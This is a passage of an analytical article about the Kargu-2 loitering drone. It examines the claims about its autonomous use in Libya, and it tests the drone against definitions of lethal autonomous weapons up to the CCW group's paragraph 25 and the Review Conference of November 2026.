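In its brochure of about August 2021, STM no longer advertised two modes and stated that the operator carries out the whole strike mission, under the "Man-in-the-Loop principle". Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering munitions*, contrasted this with STM's earlier advertising of "autonomous and manual modes" and deep learning, and warned that information from manufacturers tends to serve commercial agendas. The new statement is not literally accurate either, since in STM's own video of August 2020 the operator selected the target and the drone performed the dive.

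STM may have made the change to correct an exaggeration that had become embarrassing, or to stop advertising a function that the drone still had. The brochure does not mention removing any function, and STM still uses the sentence on its product page, which also describes the Kargu as "combat proven".

The stronger language returned in 2025 with a new payload, a radio-frequency (RF) seeker that detects transmissions and guides the drone towards them. STM (2025) lists "Autonomous Guidance Towards RF Emissions" among the drone's features, along with a 10 km range, 25 minutes' endurance and an anti-personnel munition. The intended targets include air-defence systems, jammers and the controllers of FPV drones, which pilots steer by live video. In Defence Industry Europe's *STM unveils RF seeker-equipped KARGU drone as new counter to FPV threats*, Güleryüz called this version "a fully autonomous,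 smart electronic warfare solution". STM's *Rotary Wing Loitering Munition System*, a leaflet from about May 2026, is more restrained. It says that the seeker detects emitters autonomously but that the drone neutralises them with a "man-in-the-loop".

This version of the Kargu resembles the Harpy, except that it homes in on the signal from an FPV controller, which is usually in somebody's hands, so the signal leads it to a person. It proves nothing about Libya, however. According to Janes, STM announced that it had finished integrating the seeker on 30 September 2024, more than four years after the offensive. Stop Killer Robots' paper of December 2021 mentions a payload that detects and tracks radio transmissions, but that was also after the fighting, and detecting a signal is not the same as attacking its source. The claim about 2020 also involves a different sensor, a camera that the drone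 used to find trucks or soldiers, and STM could add a radio seeker to a drone that had never been able to find targets that way.

The drone has continued to sell despite the controversy. Valpolini (2025), in *IDEF 2025*, reported exports of the Kargu to more than ten countries, and used "killer drones" and "loitering munitions" in the same sentence without suggesting that the terms might conflict. Yaylali, in *STM secures first European export of Kargu and Alpagu loitering munitions*, reported that an unnamed European member of NATO is also a customer.

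### The "first" attack, five years later

In March 2026, Wikipedia's *Lethal autonomous weapon* still said that a Kargu 2 "hunted down and attacked a human target in Libya", and attributed this to the UN Panel. The Panel did not specify one drone or one human target, but Business Insider's June 2021 headline did. *An introduction to the issue of Autonomous Weapons* (Jones, 2021), which was still on the Future of Life Institute's website in 2026, lists "First documented use of an autonomous weapon" under March 2021. The Panel's report appeared that month, a year after the offensive began.

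On 10 June 2026 New Scientist, which had published Hambling's article five years earlier, reported a Ukrainian test of drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Its headline, as recorded in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), presented the killings in Ukraine as the first by such drones. The test reportedly took place near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, with the drones in a "Terminator mode", according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The journal wrote that the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of such weapons against people, overlooking the earlier reports about Libya.

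Wilkins, in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, went further and called it the "first confirmed death". The evidence was an interview with a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, who said of the drone that "we just launch it" and everything it finds in the area will be dead. One interview is weak evidence for the word "confirmed", but no one with comparable knowledge has publicly said that the Kargu-2 attacked whatever it found in Libya.

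## Testing the Kargu-2 against definitions of an autonomous weapon

Governments and organisations define autonomous weapons differently, so even a complete record of the fighting in Libya would not settle which label fits the Kargu-2. Wyatt, in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, calls the search for a definition a major obstacle to regulating or banning such weapons.

Three hypothetical strikes show where the definitions differ. In the first, the operator marks one man on the screen and the drone dives at him. In the second, the operator gives the drone an area and a class of target, such as military trucks, and the software chooses the target. In the third, the operator designates a particular convoy and the drone picks one of its vehicles. The third is the closest to the UN Panel's report, in which drones pursued supply convoys.

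Testing the Kargu-2 against these definitions does not produce a legal finding. None of them is a treaty rule or determines whether a particular attack was lawful. The newest also dates from 2026, while the fighting took place in 2020.

### From China's criteria to paragraph 25

In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, China proposed one of the narrowest definitions of a lethal autonomous weapons system. Such a weapon carries a lethal payload, works without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, attacks regardless of conditions and targets, and learns from its surroundings until its abilities exceed human expectations. According to the University of Queensland's *Autonomous weapon systems*, no existing weapon fits this description, and none is likely to soon. A government could therefore support a ban on such systems without giving up any weapon it already has.

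The Kargu-2 would fall outside China's definition in all three strikes, because its operator can break off an attack. The operator would lose that ability if the data link broke, but the definition also requires a weapon that teaches itself new functions, and STM's brochures do not describe the drone doing this in flight.

The Red Cross's definition of May 2021 covers far more. It describes an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A person switches the weapon on, but the weapon itself triggers the strike when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". The user therefore does not choose, or even know, exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A drone that searches an area for trucks fits this definition closely, but one that dives at a man marked as its target does not. The convoy strike is harder to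 classify. The definition probably covers it too, because the user knows which convoy the drone will attack but not which vehicle, and the software picks the vehicle by matching it to a profile.

The current US directive, 3000.09, dates from January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if the operator can override it. The abort function that STM emphasises would exclude the Kargu-2 from China's category but not from the US definition.

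The directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) places certain fire-and-forget missiles in this category. A drone that can attack only a person an operator has selected, or a vehicle in a selected convoy, would also belong there. The directive applies to both categories, as the text annotated by Scharre (2023) shows. The service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

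The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revised between sessions. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December, describes a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Under sub-paragraph A, a weapon stays in the category even if an operator sets the parameters of its targets, so telling a drone to look for trucks does not count as human target selection. According to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors the talks, the chair added this sub-paragraph and restored the word "identify" in the same revision.

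The GGE adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September 2026. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari quotes the new wording of the report's paragraph 25. A lethal autonomous weapons system is now "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without "intervention by a human being operating the system", and able to do so "in a way that results in loss of life".

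Before the adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how the group understood these words. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, he called the paragraph a working characterisation, meaning a provisional description rather than a binding definition. He said that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them. A system's purpose and primary function do not matter, and the group had considered proposals based on those criteria without adopting them. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said. A manufacturer therefore could not exclude a drone from the category by saying it had designed the drone for use with an operator.

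The table shows whether each definition would cover a drone that could carry out only the type of strike named in the column heading.

| Definition | One marked man | Any truck in an area | A vehicle in a designated convoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | No | No | No |
| Red Cross, 2021 | No | Yes | Probably |
| US directive 3000.09, 2023 | No, semi-autonomous | Yes | No, semi-autonomous |
| GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | No | Yes | Probably |
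| Paragraph 25, September 2026 | No | Yes | No |

### Why the convoy is the difficult case

Paragraph 25(a) has an exception, missing from the December 2025 draft, for a convoy that an operator has designated. A weapon stays in the category even if people have set the range of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if they have chosen a "specific group of targets".

Delegates disagreed over this exception on 31 August (United Nations, 2026). Germany noted that some delegations feared the characterisation would become too narrow if it excluded systems such as fire-and-forget missiles. Ireland called the sentence a loophole. Bangladesh wanted to reorder the words to "a group of specific targets", a change that Panama and Colombia also supported and attributed to the Red Cross. Under that wording, a person would have to choose each truck rather than just designate the convoy.

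In den Bosch kept the phrase "specific group of targets" and explained it on 4 September. It means a group determined by the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack, and he gave the example of a particular formation they had identified. The exception does not apply if they name only a category or class and the system decides which objects within it to attack.

If an operator watches six trucks leave a depot and designates them, and the drone then dives at the third, the exception applies because a person chose that convoy. If the operator had instead sent the drone to attack any military truck on the coast road, the exception would not apply, even if the drone hit the same truck.

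In practice the distinction is less clear, because the drone has to recognise the convoy when it arrives. Software that can tell a truck from a car may be unable to tell these six trucks from six others. The operator's designation then does little more than mark out a search area, so it would be reasonable to treat the strike as an area search. Ireland raised the related problem that the operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. Brazil had proposed an addition to deal with this, which Panama described as a reference to the moment and circumstances of the attack. The problem is smaller for the Kargu-2 than for the Harpy, which can circle for hours, but half an hour of flight is still long enough for a convoy to mix with civilian traffic.

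### What the software could do in 2020

Under a capability test, the drone's software matters more than its record in Libya. Suppose the Kargu-2s there had a setting for searching an area and attacking whatever matched a class of target, but no crew used it and an operator marked every target. On the chair's reading of paragraph 25, the Kargu-2 would still have been a lethal autonomous weapons system, even though the headlines about a drone that attacked soldiers on its own would have been false.

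The Turkish denials therefore do not all affect whether the Kargu-2 counts as an autonomous weapon. The procurement chief, İsmail Demir, and the unnamed military sources described how soldiers used the drone, so the label would still apply even if their statements were true. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone had the capability. If he was right about the drones in Libya, paragraph 25 does not cover them.

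The UN Panel's sentence about drones that needed no data connection also describes a capability, but it supports the label "autonomous weapon" only if the drones were programmed to choose their own targets. The War Zone's account of an area-search mode is still the closest public description of such a function, and it does not mention any test.

The exception for designated groups complicates this, because a crew could send a drone capable of an area search against one particular convoy. If the exception applies to each attack separately, the drone stops counting as an autonomous weapon for that flight and counts as one again on the next. A government could then keep a weapon out of the category by promising that its crews always designate their targets. In den Bosch's emphasis on capability favours a different reading, in which the exception covers only systems that can do no more than attack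 what people have designated. That reading is more consistent, but it rests largely on a chair's statement, which governments could contest in later negotiations. Sari expects the questions left open by paragraph 25 to come up again in those negotiations.

### Whether the wording covers too much

One could object that this test is too broad because it also covers weapons few people have in mind when they talk about killer robots, such as the Harpy and perhaps landmines. *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (Al Qubaisi, 2025) counts both anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines as autonomous weapons. If "capable" includes whatever a programmer could add, almost any armed drone with a camera would also qualify.

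The best reply about the Harpy is that the wording should cover it, since no person chooses which radar it attacks. A weapon that falls within the category is also not necessarily banned. The December 2025 draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. For other autonomous weapons, it calls for limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements.

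More detailed rules could treat the Harpy and the Kargu-2 differently. In a working paper for the August session, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It also recommended restricting other autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and air-defence radars, which are always military. The Harpy could satisfy both rules. A Kargu-2 would break the ban if it searched for soldiers, and the restriction if it searched for pick-up trucks, because a pick-up becomes a military objective only through its use. In March the ICRC (2026) warned that recognising such objects depends on "nuanced, context-dependent cues" that a general target profile handles badly. This matters in a war like Libya's, where fighters and traders may drive the same trucks.

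The reply for landmines is less complete. A pressure mine reacts to weight, and it is doubtful whether that counts as identifying a target. Mines also have their own protocol under the CCW, and the December 2025 draft allowed for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". States could therefore exclude mines by name, but they would be admitting that the general wording was too broad.

The possibility of reprogramming is the most serious difficulty in classifying the Kargu-2. It is sensible to judge a weapon by the software and settings its users can actually use. A search mode then counts as a capability if the crew can switch it on, but not if engineers would first have to write it. In den Bosch's statement did not make this distinction, and some cases would be hard to classify even with it. For example, a drone might carry a search function that only the manufacturer could unlock.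 If STM could unlock such a function in 2020, one lawyer could reasonably say that the Kargu-2 was capable of choosing its own targets, and another that the drone the crews in Libya had was not.

Sari writes that the wording, read literally, could also extend to parts of a network of sensors and computers merely because they are capable of contributing to an attack. States might then have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon. The earlier phrase "functionally integrated" excluded components without a meaningful link to a weapon. In den Bosch said that "operating together" conveys the same meaning, but Sari doubts it. The change matters little for a single Kargu-2, which carries its camera, computer and explosive on one airframe. It could matter if a larger drone found the target and passed it to a Kargu-2 automatically.

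### What Turkey and the campaigners want

Turkey submitted a working paper to the GGE in 2026, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/WP.5. On 4 September, Turkey's delegate spoke directly after In den Bosch had explained the capability test, and did not challenge it. She stated for the record that Turkey regards paragraph 25 as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. She also said that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation".

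The principle could cover much more than those two mild examples, because an operator who gives a drone an area and a class of target has also authorised its mission parameters beforehand. Turkey added that references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. The government's position in Geneva would not rule out a drone that attacks without an operator's command, something Güleryüz had said the Kargu could not do.

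The delegate also said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. This is a common concern for countries with an arms industry, but it makes the capability test hard to apply, because whether the Kargu-2 meets paragraph 25 depends on software that Turkey accepts no obligation to show anyone.

Stop Killer Robots judged the characterisation in an earlier rolling text sufficient, recommended that states not restrict it further, and wanted to leave a full definition to treaty negotiations. It objected mainly to the word "lethal", because lethality is an effect and not a characteristic of a weapons system. Panama argued similarly on 31 August that the term has no legal basis in the law of war. South Korea, by contrast, wanted to add a reference to lethal force to the opening sentence of paragraph 25.

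The final wording is closer to South Korea's request because it mentions loss of life. According to In den Bosch, the weapon needs only to be capable of killing, which limits the effect of the phrase. The Kargu-2 would meet this condition because it carries a fragmentation charge.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE recommended that the CCW's Review Conference endorse its work and decide by consensus what the group should do next. According to the UN transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes to the report at the last minute. It still wanted the report to become the basis for negotiating a protocol, and argued that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would solve nothing. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Human Rights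 Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) took a position close to Austria's, regretting that the report did not reflect all the progress in the talks but considering it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but decisions required consensus. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reported that the convention's 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate one. On 20 November they decided instead that the GGE would continue drafting until 2028. The group will recommend whether the resulting document should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). Turkey told the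 GGE in September that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, and under the consensus rule Turkey could block one on its own.
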